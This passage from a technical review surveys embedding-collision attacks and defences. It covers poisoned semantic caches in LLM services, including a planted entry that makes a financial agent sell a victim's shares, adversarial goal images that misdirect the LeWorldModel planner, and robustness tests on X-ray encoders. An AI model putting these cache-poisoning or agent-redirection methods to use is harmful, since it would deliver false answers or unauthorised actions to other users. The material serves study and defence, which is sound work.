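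These rates are for a version of the attack that tests each candidate on the target service, which is slow and easy to notice. A version that first screened candidates on a substitute had hit rates of 83.1% and 80.4%. The attacks drew from the pool of 4,185 instructions, but the sample was only 50 questions, so the true rate could easily differ by ten percentage points.

The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe 0.8 as a conservative threshold, but the target encoder was e5, for which Liang and colleagues' paraphrases all matched at 0.89. The attackers built their prompts on another encoder, BGE, from which prompts transfer to e5 unusually well. The table shows hit rates for every combination of four encoders.

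| Target encoder | Attack built on the same encoder | Best attack built on another encoder | Attacks built on the remaining two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 93.4% | 80.1% (GTE) | 55.9% (e5), 50.7% (BGE) |
| GTE | 92.1% | 78.6% (MiniLM) | 60.4% (e5), 56.1% (BGE) |
| e5 | 94.0% | 86.9% (BGE) | 58.3% (GTE), 54.2% (MiniLM) |
| BGE | 93.1% | 81.7% (e5) | 52.6% (GTE), 49.8% (MiniLM) |

Attacks transfer well within two pairs of encoders, MiniLM with GTE and e5 with BGE, and succeed about half the time from one pair to the other. Liang and colleagues found somewhat lower rates when they gave each encoder its own threshold. Prompts built on a larger BGE model collided under four other encoders between 23% and 65% of the time.

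Keeping the encoder secret has not protected commercial services, though. Zhang and colleagues' attack had hit rates of 81% on AWS and 88% on Azure. Wu and colleagues instead added an instruction to the target question and succeeded more than 80% of the time on AWS, Azure and Alibaba. Almost any encoder will place a prompt that contains the target question close to the question itself, just as a face morph contains features that any face recogniser responds to.

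In Wu and colleagues' tests on GPTCache, other people could receive the planted answer even when they rephrased the target question. On average, 95.7% of rephrased versions returned the planted answer when the attacker did not know the encoder, and 70.0% did when the attacker had tuned the prompt to the encoder. Tuning moved the prompt closer to the target question's exact wording and further from the rephrased versions.

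Ordinary traffic limits the attack. The cache returns the closest match, so a legitimate entry for nearly the same question can outrank the planted one. Wu and colleagues' success rate fell as the other stored questions became more similar to the target. Entries also expire, by default after ten seconds in Alibaba's cache, so an attacker there would have to keep planting new ones.

### Agents that act on a stored answer

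Zhang and colleagues also attacked an agent that caches its tool calls, the commands through which it uses other software. They took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, and tried to make the agent run a command that exposes a system file. The semantic cache returned the planted entry in 90.6% of cases, and the KV cache did so in 87.1%. With the semantic cache, correct tool choices fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and correct answers from 87.0% to 3.2%.

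The 8.7% is probably the share of cases in which the agent still chose the right tool. The paper describes it as the share in which the agent chose the attacker's tool, which would mean that the attack usually failed. But the cache missed the planted entry in 9.4% of cases, and an agent with 93.2% accuracy on those would choose correctly in about 8.8% of all cases.

A separate demonstration used a financial agent that could trade shares. The attacker planted a cache entry whose stored response contained an order to sell 5,000 shares of one company. When a victim later asked a harmless question about market news, the cache returned that response and the agent sold the shares from the victim's account. Without the attack, the agent gave cautious advice and traded nothing. This single case shows that the harm is possible, but not how often it would occur. The attack also depends on the application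 carrying out a stored order without asking the current user to confirm it.

### Checking the start of a fresh answer

LaCache adds a second check on each hit. It generates the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a fresh answer to the new question, then compares their embedding with that of the first 20 tokens of the stored answer. If the two embeddings are similar enough, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise, the model finishes the fresh answer. The attacker chooses the stored question but has no control over the fresh answer, because it depends only on what the victim asked.

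Liang and colleagues prove a guarantee for this check. Let y be the genuine answer, y* the planted one, d the distance between two embeddings, and δ a distance beyond which two texts rarely match. The proof makes two assumptions:

- the full answers are far apart, so d(y, y*) > δ/C for some C between 0 and 1;
- the openings keep more than a fraction C of that distance.

Multiplying the two shows that the openings are more than δ apart. If texts that far apart match with probability at most p₂, the check detects the attack with probability at least 1 − p₂. (In the paper, the fraction in the second assumption depends on the number of tokens, and the theorem requires enough tokens for it to exceed C.)

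The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from its assumptions. In the default experiments, the openings match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.70, and δ is a cosine distance of 0.30, which is the same boundary. With these settings, the theorem only means that openings too different to pass the check will not pass it. The check's usefulness therefore depends on how often a harmful answer's opening differs that much in practice.

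When an attack replaces the whole answer with something unrelated, the planted answer is usually further than δ from the genuine one, as were more than 95% of those Liang and colleagues measured. But they also give two examples of false answers, that Australia's capital is Sydney and that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level. Their similarities to the genuine openings are 0.82 and 0.83, well above 0.70, so by these figures LaCache would have served both. Sentence encoders miss a wrong name or number in an answer as easily as in a question. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation, which they think is harder to plant and less valuable to an attacker.

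LaCache works well within its scope. With the default model and encoder, it reduced the hit rate of optimised attacks from 80–97% to 0–14%. It still accepted 93% of genuine paraphrases, though this fell to 88% when the model's wording varied more or when people asked the same question in different conversational settings.

Each check took 109 milliseconds, or 69 with a faster way of generating the tokens. The system runs the check only when a question matches a stored one. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache saves 73% to 97% as much computing time as an ordinary semantic cache, assuming every hit passes the check. It saves less when answers are short. If answers averaged 32 tokens and 10% of questions matched, LaCache would use slightly more computing time than having no cache.

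Liang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker searched for prompts that passed both checks and still produced the harmful answer. It never succeeded on 200 prompts of the kind Zhang and colleagues use. This is weak evidence, because the added goals made the search much worse at matching the question. Only 13 of the 200 prompts passed the first check, compared with about 80% in the ordinary attack. For a second type of prompt, 137 passed the first check and 4 passed both.

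Another adaptive attack succeeded more often, in 17% of attempts. Its goal was an answer that begins correctly and turns harmful after the first 20 tokens. Liang and colleagues read all 34 successful answers and judged that none would plausibly replace the genuine answer, since most gave the correct answer first and then often contradicted it. Such a contradiction would warn a careful reader, but an advertisement added to a correct answer need not contradict it, and an agent might act on a harmful instruction anywhere in the answer.

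### Stricter thresholds and other checks

*Similarity Is Not Validity* compares several defences on about 2,400 planted entries, with each defence set to reject about 5% of valid hits. The table gives the share of attacks that still delivered a harmful or false answer. "Optimised collision" is Zhang and colleagues' attack. The other two attacks keep the target question recognisable and steer the model towards a wrong answer, either with an added passage or with a short, fluent rewording.

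| Defence | Optimised collision | Added passage | Fluent rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 80.2% | 30.0% |
| Stricter threshold | 4.1% | 48.6% | 22.0% |
| Secret text added to every question | 0% | 27.6% | 18.4% |
| LaCache | 0% | 44.9% | 5.6% |
| Language model as judge | 0% | 23.6% | 6.4% |
| Deletion check | 1.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

A stricter threshold stops most optimised collisions, because they are rarely as close to the target question as a real paraphrase is. It is much less effective against an attacker who starts from that question. Wu and colleagues similarly found that their attack kept working until the threshold exceeded 0.95, where a cache would also miss many legitimate rephrasings.

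LaCache blocked only 37% of the entries with an added passage and 39% of the fluent rewordings. Those figures understate its value, because they include entries that failed to mislead the model, and LaCache should let correct answers through. The attack success rates in the table are a fairer measure, but even by that measure LaCache is weak against added passages, where the false answer often differs from the true one only in a name.

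*Similarity Is Not Validity* proposes the deletion check in the last row as a defence. The check removes pieces of the stored question and tests whether what remains is closer to the new question than the full stored question was. If so, the stored question probably contains something that the new one doesn't. A second test checks for signs that the removed words affected the stored answer, so that a harmless phrase like "Please tell me" doesn't cause a rejection. The system computes most of this in advance, so it adds only about 0.1 milliseconds or less per hit, whereas the language model judge takes 4.4 seconds.

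The check still worked fairly well when attackers knew about it. An attacker who knew the exact wording of the victim's question and optimised against the check succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% without a defence. But the method detects an attacker's additions, so it catches fewer ordinary mistakes. Based on the paper's figures, it would reject about 35% of the invalid hits on LMArena but only about 3% on a set of search queries, a lower rate than the 5% of valid hits it rejects by mistake.

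### Separate caches

The most direct defence is to give each user a separate cache, so that nobody can receive an answer planted by someone else. Zhang and colleagues discuss this but do not measure its effect on efficiency. Separate caches could lose much of the saving, since most of it comes from different people asking similar questions, and the service would also have to store many near-identical entries.

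Giving each customer company its own cache would be a compromise, but if a company runs a public chatbot, all of the chatbot's users would still share one cache, and an attacker could be one of them. Separating caches also doesn't prevent accidental collisions. Someone who asks for the adult dose of a medicine and then the child dose could still get the adult dose both times.

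## World models that plan towards a false goal

Some robot-control programs take a picture of the desired result from the user and look for actions whose predicted outcome has nearly the same embedding as that picture. An attacker who can change the picture's embedding can therefore change what the robot does without altering the program. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng et al., 2026) demonstrates this on LeWorldModel, a small model that plans from camera pictures.

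### How LeWorldModel plans

A world model predicts how a scene will change if a robot takes a given action. It could predict the next camera picture pixel by pixel, but a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) uses latent prediction instead, and so predicts only the picture's embedding. It has two parts:

- an encoder, which turns the picture at time t into an embedding z_t;
- a predictor, which takes z_t and an action a_t and estimates the next embedding, ẑ_{t+1}.

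Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained both parts together on recordings of pictures and actions, without rewards or labels. The model has 15 million parameters, and its embeddings have 192 numbers. One of its test tasks is Push-T, a simulation in which a disc has to push a T-shaped block into the position shown in a goal picture. Planning takes five steps:

1. Encode the current picture and the goal picture. Call the goal's embedding z_g.
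2. Draw 300 random sequences of actions and predict the final embedding, ẑ_H, that each would lead to.
3. Give each sequence the cost ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², the squared straight-line distance to the goal's embedding.
4. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences, draw 300 new ones similar to them, and repeat for up to 30 rounds.
5. Carry out the resulting plan, take a new picture and plan again.

Suppose the goal's embedding is (3, 4). A plan that ends at (4, 3) has a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from the goal, and one that ends at (4, −3) has a squared distance of 1 + 49 = 50, so the planner chooses the first. If someone alters the goal picture so that its embedding becomes (4, −3), the second plan's distance falls to 0 and the planner chooses it instead, because it has no other information about what the user wants.

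### The regulariser

LeWorldModel's training objective has an extra term, a regulariser called SIGReg, to prevent collapse, in which every picture gets the same embedding. SIGReg, introduced in *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. At each training step, it projects a batch of embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each one differ from a standard bell curve. If all the embeddings were identical, every projection would be a single spike and the penalty would be large.

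Balestriero and LeCun chose this shape because they proved that, under stated conditions, it minimises error when nobody knows which tasks the embeddings will be used for. The proof concerns the cloud of embeddings as a whole. SIGReg depends on which embeddings are in the batch but not on which picture produced each one, so if the encoder swapped the embeddings of two pictures, the penalty would stay the same. SIGReg also doesn't limit how far an embedding may move when a few pixels change.

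SIGReg is also a fairly weak test of how the embeddings are distributed. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, constructed batches of 256 embeddings that used only 48 of 64 dimensions, and SIGReg scored them as more Gaussian than real Gaussian samples. Duplicating one embedding in a batch of that size raised the penalty by only 0.8%. A stricter regulariser would detect such batches, but it still wouldn't constrain an image that an attacker makes after training.

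### The goal-image attack

Bhosikar and colleagues' attacker has the encoder's weights and can alter the goal picture, but can't change the model or the planner. The attacker first renders the same scene with the block in a false position, then searches for an altered goal picture o′ that minimises

‖E(o′) − E(õ)‖²,

where E is the encoder and õ is the false scene. No pixel of o′ may differ from the original by more than ε. This is Sabour and colleagues' attack with the false scene as the guide picture. It takes about half a second on one graphics processor.

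To find out what the altered embeddings represented, Bhosikar and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate positions from the embeddings of unaltered pictures. The attack did not use this network, which had a typical error of 1.2 pixels for the block. They counted an attack as successful if the network's estimate was closer to the false position than to the true one.

| False scene | Success at ε = 4/255 | Success at ε = 8/255 |
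|---|---|---|
| Block moved 9 pixels | 95% | – |
| Block turned 45 degrees | 81% | 95% |
| Block moved 17 pixels | 73% | 98% |
| Block moved 35 pixels | 24% | 90% |
| Disc moved 9 pixels | 90% | – |

The paper's abstract says that a change of 4/255 makes the encoder encode the block at an "arbitrary, attacker-chosen pose" in 73% to 95% of scenes. The first three rows fall within that range, but the fourth shows that the attacker's choice is limited at this setting. Random noise of up to 8/255 succeeded in under 1% of scenes.

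Bhosikar and colleagues then ran the planner on altered goal pictures in all four of LeWorldModel's test environments. In Two-Room, an agent goes through a door to a target position. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to match a given pose, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the true goal. The "false scene" column shows what a perfect attack would achieve, because the planner received an ordinary picture of the false goal in those runs.

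| Environment | No attack | Noise, 8/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | False scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0 | 87.7 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Two-Room | 86.0 | 87.2 | 38.4 | 30.0 | 32.4 | 38.4 |
| Reacher | 61.2 | 60.4 | 29.6 | 26.0 | 20.4 | 17.6 |
| Cube | 70.0 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 50.0 | 55.6 |

On Push-T, the attack often steered the planner towards the false goal rather than just making it fail. At 8/255, the block ended closer to the false position than to the true one in 65% of runs. Altering the live camera images instead of the goal reduced success by about as much, to 35.3% at 4/255.

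A small error in the encoded position can make a plan fail. With the block moved 35 pixels in the false scene, the estimated position shifted more than halfway to the false one in only 24% of scenes at 4/255, yet planning success still fell to 25%. Push-T requires the block to end within about 9 pixels of its target, so even a shift of less than halfway can make the planner miss.

The encoder was no harder to fool on Cube than on Push-T. At 8/255, the attack removed 97% of the squared distance between the goal's embedding and the false scene's on both tasks. Cube seems more resistant because in 73% of runs the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start. In the 67 runs where the arm had to move the cube, success fell from 38.8% to 28.4%, a drop that could be due to chance in so small a sample.

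### What the distance measures

The planner's cost function is useful only if scenes that differ more have embeddings that are further apart. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of Push-T images. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation between embedding distance and difference in physical state was only 0.13, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the pairs in the same order. It was 0.70 for DINO-WM, a world model that uses DINOv2's pretrained encoder.

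Hu and colleagues explain that an embedding can contain a fact that hardly affects the distance between embeddings. If an embedding is (p, 0.01 × q), you can recover q exactly by multiplying the second number by 100, but a change in q barely moves the embedding. They conclude that the physical state may have little influence on LeWorldModel's distances.

Bhosikar and colleagues found that the block, at least, has a large influence. Moving it by one pixel shifted the embedding by 0.82 on average, compared with 0.28 for the disc. When they took two unrelated scenes and copied only the block's position and angle from one to the other, this produced 99% of the average squared distance between such scenes. Copying only the disc's position produced 44%. (The two add up to more than 100% because their effects on the embedding overlap.)

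The correlation is low because the distance levels off as the block moves farther. A block moved 16 pixels already produces 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and one moved 32 pixels produces 88%. Beyond that, the distance is about the same for all pairs, and most random pairs are in this range. Bhosikar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 across all pairs, close to Hu and colleagues' 0.13. It rose to 0.41 among the 5% of pairs with the most similar states and to 0.57 among the closest 0.1%. The distance is therefore most informative when the block is nearly in place and the planner is making its final corrections.

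The encoding is also curved, so the embedding changes direction even when the block moves steadily in a straight line. Bhosikar and colleagues compared the embedding's direction of change for a tiny movement of the block with its direction for larger ones. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 for movements of 2 pixels, 0.65 for 16 and 0.28 for 32. No single direction in the embedding space stands for "block further left", so an attacker can't redirect the planner with one simple edit to the encoder's weights. An attacker can avoid this problem by searching for a separate change to each picture.

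Bhosikar and colleagues' evidence only partly supports their claim that this geometry causes the vulnerability. The block's large influence on distance explains why a false block position ruins plans, but not why tiny pixel changes can produce one. The disc has less influence and a much straighter encoding, yet the attack could falsify its position about as easily.

### Why the target has to be a valid scene

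An attacker could push the goal's embedding in any direction, but most directions don't correspond to a real scene. When Bhosikar and colleagues pushed the embedding as far as possible from its original value, the disc's estimated position changed too. If the attacker instead aims for the embedding of a scene in which only the block has moved, the rest of the goal stays largely intact, so the planner pursues a coherent false goal.

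The target picture also has to look like the pictures the encoder learned from. For Reacher, Bhosikar and colleagues' first renderer drew the checkerboard floor slightly out of position. This error moved the embedding by a squared distance of 223, compared with 193 for the arm movement they wanted to imitate. Replacing the goal with such a picture cut success from 56% to 27%, even though the arm was in the right place. If they had kept these pictures, they would have attributed failures caused by the misplaced floor to the attack.

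They therefore took Reacher's false goals from real frames of the same recording. Even then, closeness in the embedding space overstated how far the encoded arm had moved. At 4/255, the attack cut the squared distance to the false goal by 82%, but the arm's estimated pose was closer to the false pose in only 59% of 80 test images.

### Checks that missed the attack

Of the three built-in measures that might offer some protection, two, SIGReg and the prediction loss, show whether training went well. Recalculating them on ordinary data after the attack gives the same results as before, because the attacker hasn't changed the model. SIGReg also doesn't work as an alarm on incoming pictures. When Bhosikar and colleagues tried this, it flagged between 49% and 100% of harmless recordings that contained little movement, because similar pictures don't form a Gaussian cloud.

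The third is the surprise score, the squared distance between the model's predicted embedding of the next picture and the encoder's actual embedding of it. Maes and colleagues found that the score rose sharply when an object jumped to a new place, but rose less, and not significantly, when an object changed colour.

Bhosikar and colleagues tested the score on 498 short recordings, with the threshold set to flag 5% of unaltered ones. When they altered a single camera picture, the block seemed to jump, and the score flagged every recording. When they altered every picture so that the block was consistently out of place, it appeared to move smoothly, and the score flagged only 57% of recordings at an alteration size of 4/255.

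The score is calculated by comparing the model's prediction with the next camera image. The goal image can't be checked this way because the model doesn't predict it. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal's embedding with that of the first camera image, but they didn't test this. It may not help much, because the false goal's embedding is close to that of a scene the user could plausibly have asked for.

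### Retraining the encoder

In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) attacked LeWorldModel and three other world models in a similar way, by altering the camera pictures. They also proved that a better predictor can't compensate for a vulnerable encoder. If slightly altered pictures of two different scenes have the same embedding, the predictor makes the same prediction for both when given the same action. If that action leads to different results in the two scenes, at least one prediction is wrong. In their experiments, training the predictor on attacked pictures improved the robustness of planning little, if at all, and reduced success on unaltered pictures.

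Adversarial training worked much better when they applied it to the encoder. If x′ is the altered version of a training picture x whose embedding moves the most, the training reduces

‖E(x′) − E_original(x)‖²,

so that the altered picture keeps the embedding the original encoder gave the unaltered one. On Push-T at 8/255, the attack on LeWorldModel removed 69% of the squared distance to the target before retraining and 4% after it. Planning success returned nearly to its level without an attack. On Cosmos 3, a large Nvidia model tested on recordings of real robots, the figure fell from 46% to 18% at 4/255, so that defence is only partial.

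DINO-WM was as easy to attack as LeWorldModel in this test, at 68% before retraining, even though its distances match the physical state far better. Good alignment therefore doesn't seem to protect an encoder. Hu and colleagues' training method improved LeWorldModel's alignment and raised planning success, but they designed it to improve planning, not as a defence.

Rathbun and colleagues did not test the goal-image attack, but their defence should help against it too, because the goal passes through the same encoder. The defence assumes that no change within the limit alters the true scene, which was false for Tramèr and colleagues' digits. This assumption is more reasonable for Push-T at 8/255, because moving the block changes the pixels along its edges by much more than that. It would be riskier in a scene with faint objects.

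### What the attacker needs

Bhosikar and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and they tested planning only in simulation. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, which are public for LeWorldModel, and has to alter the digital picture rather than an object in front of the camera. Bhosikar and colleagues leave attacks without the weights to future work.

The attacker also needs a picture of the false scene. Bhosikar and colleagues usually made one with the simulator, which an outsider may not have. But for Reacher, they used recorded frames as the false goals, so a photograph from the right camera might be enough.

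An attacker who can alter the goal picture could also replace it with an ordinary picture of a different goal. On Push-T, replacing the picture did more damage than the hidden change at 4/255 (18.3% versus 32.3% task success), and it requires no knowledge of the encoder. The hidden change is worth the extra work only if a person or some other check will screen the goal picture before the robot starts.

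### JEPA encoders on chest X-rays

Medical researchers also use JEPA encoders. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, tested four of them by altering chest X-rays in ways that should leave the diagnosis unchanged and measuring how far the embeddings moved. A large movement is the opposite failure to a collision, because the encoding changes while the meaning stays the same. The paper did not search for collisions.

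They froze each encoder and trained a small network on top of it to recognise 14 diseases. The table gives the network's AUROC on 1,000 test images, averaged over the diseases. Guessing gives 0.5. The first two alterations are black-box attacks, and the others are each shown at the largest setting tested.

| Alteration | CheXWorld | X-WIN | RadJEPA | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
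| SPSA attack | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Boundary attack | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Random noise | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Brighter | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| More contrast | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

I-JEPA, the only encoder trained on everyday photographs, was the most sensitive to noise and to both attacks. Noise reduced the cosine similarity between its original and altered embeddings to 0.33. The three medical encoders were more sensitive to brightness and contrast, which vary between X-ray machines. With so few test images, small differences such as RadJEPA's slight improvement under noise may be due to chance. The classifiers' accuracy was also low to begin with, so it could not fall much.

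The effect of noise on I-JEPA doesn't contradict the Push-T result, because the X-ray study used stronger noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the weakest noise in that study was nearly three times as strong as the noise that left LeWorldModel's planning unaffected.

Mansur and colleagues report that similarity was often lowest at the mildest brightness and contrast settings, but these settings seem to be mislabelled. They numbered the settings from the lowest factor to the highest, so their "mildest" brightness setting multiplies every pixel by 0.3, which makes the picture much darker.

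They then retrained the small network on original and altered X-rays together. Similarity rose above 0.97 in nearly every case, and I-JEPA's average AUROC on altered images rose from 0.58 to 0.68. They say that training never optimised similarity directly, but the training objective contains the term 1 − cosine similarity, so the high scores are unsurprising. High similarity also doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis, since RadJEPA's AUROC on brightened X-rays was 0.53 both before and after retraining. A network can make two embeddings agree by discarding whatever differs between them, including signs of disease, and it can't recover information the encoder has already lost.

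## What the cases share and when an embedding check can be relied on

In all seven cases, a system treated two inputs as the same because their embeddings, or outputs computed from them, were close.

| Case | What training rewarded | What the check assumed | Route to a collision | Access needed | Measured result | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | The correct label | Same output, same content | Redraw a digit within the permitted change | None | A certified model agreed with people on 12% of hand-altered digits | Training on both kinds of attack, in part |
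| Perceptual hashes | Similar embeddings for altered copies | Same bits, same picture | Gradient search | Weights and a list of hashes | 90.8% of pictures forged to match the list | Second hash and human review, both only planned |
| Face recognition | Telling the people in the training set apart | High similarity, one person | Blend two photos | Two photos | One encoder accepted 97.3% of blends as both people | An official taking the photo |
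| Shared embeddings | Matching pictures to captions | Close embeddings, same subject | Gradient search towards a caption | Weights, or a related encoder | 100% of labels replaced | Rebuilding the picture, in one adaptive test |
| Sentence embeddings | Matching texts that belong together | High similarity, same meaning | Change a word or two | None | 56 of 56 changed instructions approved | A small network comparing texts word by word |
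| Semantic caches | Matching texts that belong together | Close question, same answer | Search for wording, or include the target question | An ordinary account | 86.9% of target questions got the planted entry | Deletion check, which let through 0.6% to 2.6% |
| World models | Predicting the next embedding | Short distance, goal reached | Gradient search towards a false scene | Weights and the goal picture | Planning success fell from 87% to 32% | Retraining the encoder, against a similar attack |

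The percentages can't be ranked because each study defined success differently. In several rows, the attack and the defence also come from different experiments.

### Collisions with and without a search

The attacks on hashes, shared embeddings and world models use gradients to find pixel changes that mean nothing to a person. These changes rely on quirks of one encoder or a closely related one, so retraining the encoder or reconstructing the image can remove much of their effect.

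Making a face morph or a reversed sentence requires no gradients, and the result will probably work on other encoders trained for the same purpose. The better defences used information that a single similarity score leaves out, such as who took the photograph or which words differ.

Attackers will probably choose whichever method is easier. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a proposed attack in which someone alters a cheque so that a classifier reads a larger amount. They argue that cheque fraud already works without fooling any classifier, and that a bank teller who saw that the amounts disagreed would reverse the payment sooner. They also note that knocking over a stop sign is easier than designing stickers that make a self-driving car misread it. A gradient attack shows that an encoder has a weakness, but the most likely attack may be much cruder.

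### How well Goodhart's law fits

Forged hashes, illusions and altered goal pictures are clear cases of Goodhart's law, because the checks mostly worked on ordinary inputs but failed on inputs found by searching for a better score. But the term "adversarial example" describes these cases at least as well, and researchers who use it usually state how much the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, treat their attack on semantic caches as an adversarial example for the embedding model.

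Some of the sentence checks aren't examples of Goodhart's law, because the measure never tracked the goal. Reversed instructions often scored higher than faithful rewrites before any optimisation. The celebrity portraits that happen to share a hash don't fit either, because nobody optimised them. Morphs are a borderline case. People make them to deceive, but an ordinary blend of two faces works without being adjusted to raise its similarity score. The decision to blend could count as optimisation, but then every other deliberate deception would too.

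Goodhart's law is more informative when a system's own search causes the failure and nobody intends to deceive the system. This happened in the synonym attack, which favoured changes of meaning that its similarity check missed. It can also happen when planning with a world model. The objective Maes and colleagues used for LeWorldModel did not test whether a shorter distance to the goal's embedding means a better result, so a plan based on a mistaken prediction can score as well as a sound one.

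*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often two common planning methods end in such plans on released world models, with no attacker present. Restricting the actions to a permitted range removed only some of these plans. Unlike the term "adversarial example", Goodhart's law implies that a more thorough search, which would normally improve a plan, may make it worse in this setting.

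Research on defences has had a similar problem. According to Gilmer and colleagues, robustness to small pixel changes began as a toy problem that was easy to score, and researchers hoped its solutions would carry over to other problems. The best solutions optimised the score directly and didn't seem to carry over. In 2018, nobody had broken the leading MNIST defence while changing each pixel by at most 0.3, the limit it was designed for. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit but changed only background pixels, each digit stayed readable and the defence failed on every image. Drawing a line at a random angle across the digit fooled it after a median of six attempts.

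Goodhart's law can also describe training, which optimises a loss in place of the sameness people want. But training can't explain the collisions in SIFT and PhotoDNA, because people designed both by hand.

### Average error and worst-case error

A false match rate is an average over ordinary pairs. If the rate is p and someone makes n independent random attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

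1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% in a thousand attempts and 63% in a million.

An attacker who learns from each attempt needs far fewer attempts than one who guesses at random. A lock with six dials has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs to try at most 60 settings. A similarity score helps an attacker in the same way, because it shows whether the last change helped. A gradient is more useful still, because it shows how to adjust every pixel at once. Bhosikar and colleagues needed about 120 steps per picture to mislead LeWorldModel. Random noise twice the size of their changes had almost no effect on planning, so tests with random noise would have suggested that the planner was safe.

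A model with a very low average error can still have errors close to almost every input. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on an artificial task with many dimensions, in which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million random test points. A sphere shows how this is possible. In 500 dimensions, nearly all the surface of a sphere of radius 1 lies close to the equator, and a cap around the pole that holds one hundred-millionth of the surface begins about 0.25 above the equator. If a model is wrong only inside that cap, random tests will almost never reveal the errors, but an adversary can get a typical point into the cap by moving it about a quarter of the radius.

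The earlier work also proved that, on this task, the model could become much more robust only if its ordinary error fell. Nobody had shown that robustness and error are as tightly linked for photographs.

Gilmer's co-author Ian Goodfellow takes a different view in the same paper, arguing that the number of possible errors often matters less than how easy they are to find, whether they repeat reliably and whether other models share them. For example, one standard attack takes a single step in a direction calculated from the gradient. The inputs it can reach are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible inputs, yet most undefended models fail on them.

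Ordinary error still matters for security. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary submits unmodified inputs until the system gets one wrong. A defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack easier.

### When two checks are better than one

If two checks each accept a wrong pair once in 1,000 tries, adding the second seems to reduce the rate to one in a million. The general rule is

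P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed).

The one-in-a-million figure is right only if the second check fails no more often on pairs that got past the first than on other pairs. If it accepts half of the pairs that got past the first, the combined failure rate is one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher.

Transfer experiments estimate the second factor for attacks. If 80% of the prompts built to collide under one encoder also collide under another, the second encoder stops only a fifth of them. For the semantic caches, transfer between the four encoders ranged from about 50% to 87%, far higher than if the encoders failed independently. Transfer was much lower between the less closely related image encoders, until the researchers optimised each illusion against both families at once. A low transfer rate is reassuring only if the attacker doesn't know about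 the second encoder or has no good substitute for it.

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) provide evidence in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* that encoders trained in different ways fail partly independently. When they attacked an image encoder trained with the DINO method, it classified only 35.5% of altered animal pictures correctly. When they combined it with two differently trained encoders, none of them hardened against attacks, accuracy on altered pictures rose to 59.4%. Adding more encoders to their full system didn't necessarily help.

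Checks that use different kinds of evidence, such as a passport's photo and its fingerprints, are more likely to be independent than two face encoders, which must both rely on the same facial features.

### Hardened encoders

Developers can also try to remove the collisions from the encoder itself. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) proposes doing this with adversarial training. A prior is an assumption built into a model before it sees the data. Here, the assumption is that changes too small to matter to people shouldn't change the encoding much.

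In one experiment, researchers adjusted the pixels of one photograph to match the embedding of another. The result still looked like the first photograph when they used an ordinary ResNet-50, but resembled the second when they used an adversarially trained one, even if the second showed a kind of object absent from the training data. When they limited how much the pixels could change, the search got close to the target embedding only when the limit was much larger than the changes used in adversarial training.

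An embedding check needs this property, because an attacker who has to make a picture look like the target can no longer hide what it shows. But the evidence covers only one kind of search on one kind of network. Feather and colleagues later found that people had more trouble recognising metamers from such networks than natural images. The prior also depends on choosing the right changes to ignore, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with digits.

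Hardening can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares defences for CLIP on ordinary pictures and on pictures altered by up to 1/255 per pixel. TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE retrain the encoder on attacked pictures. TTC and DOC leave it unchanged and add a small alteration to each suspicious picture to undo the attacker's. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of inputs that would have to be attacks before the defence produced fewer errors than plain CLIP, if all errors count equally.

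| Defence | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, altered pictures | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2.7% | – |
| TeCoA | 40.2% | 26.5% | 47% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 28.8% | 43% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% | 38% |
| TTC | 58.8% | 40.1% | 7% |
| DOC | 59.6% | 46.0% | 4% |

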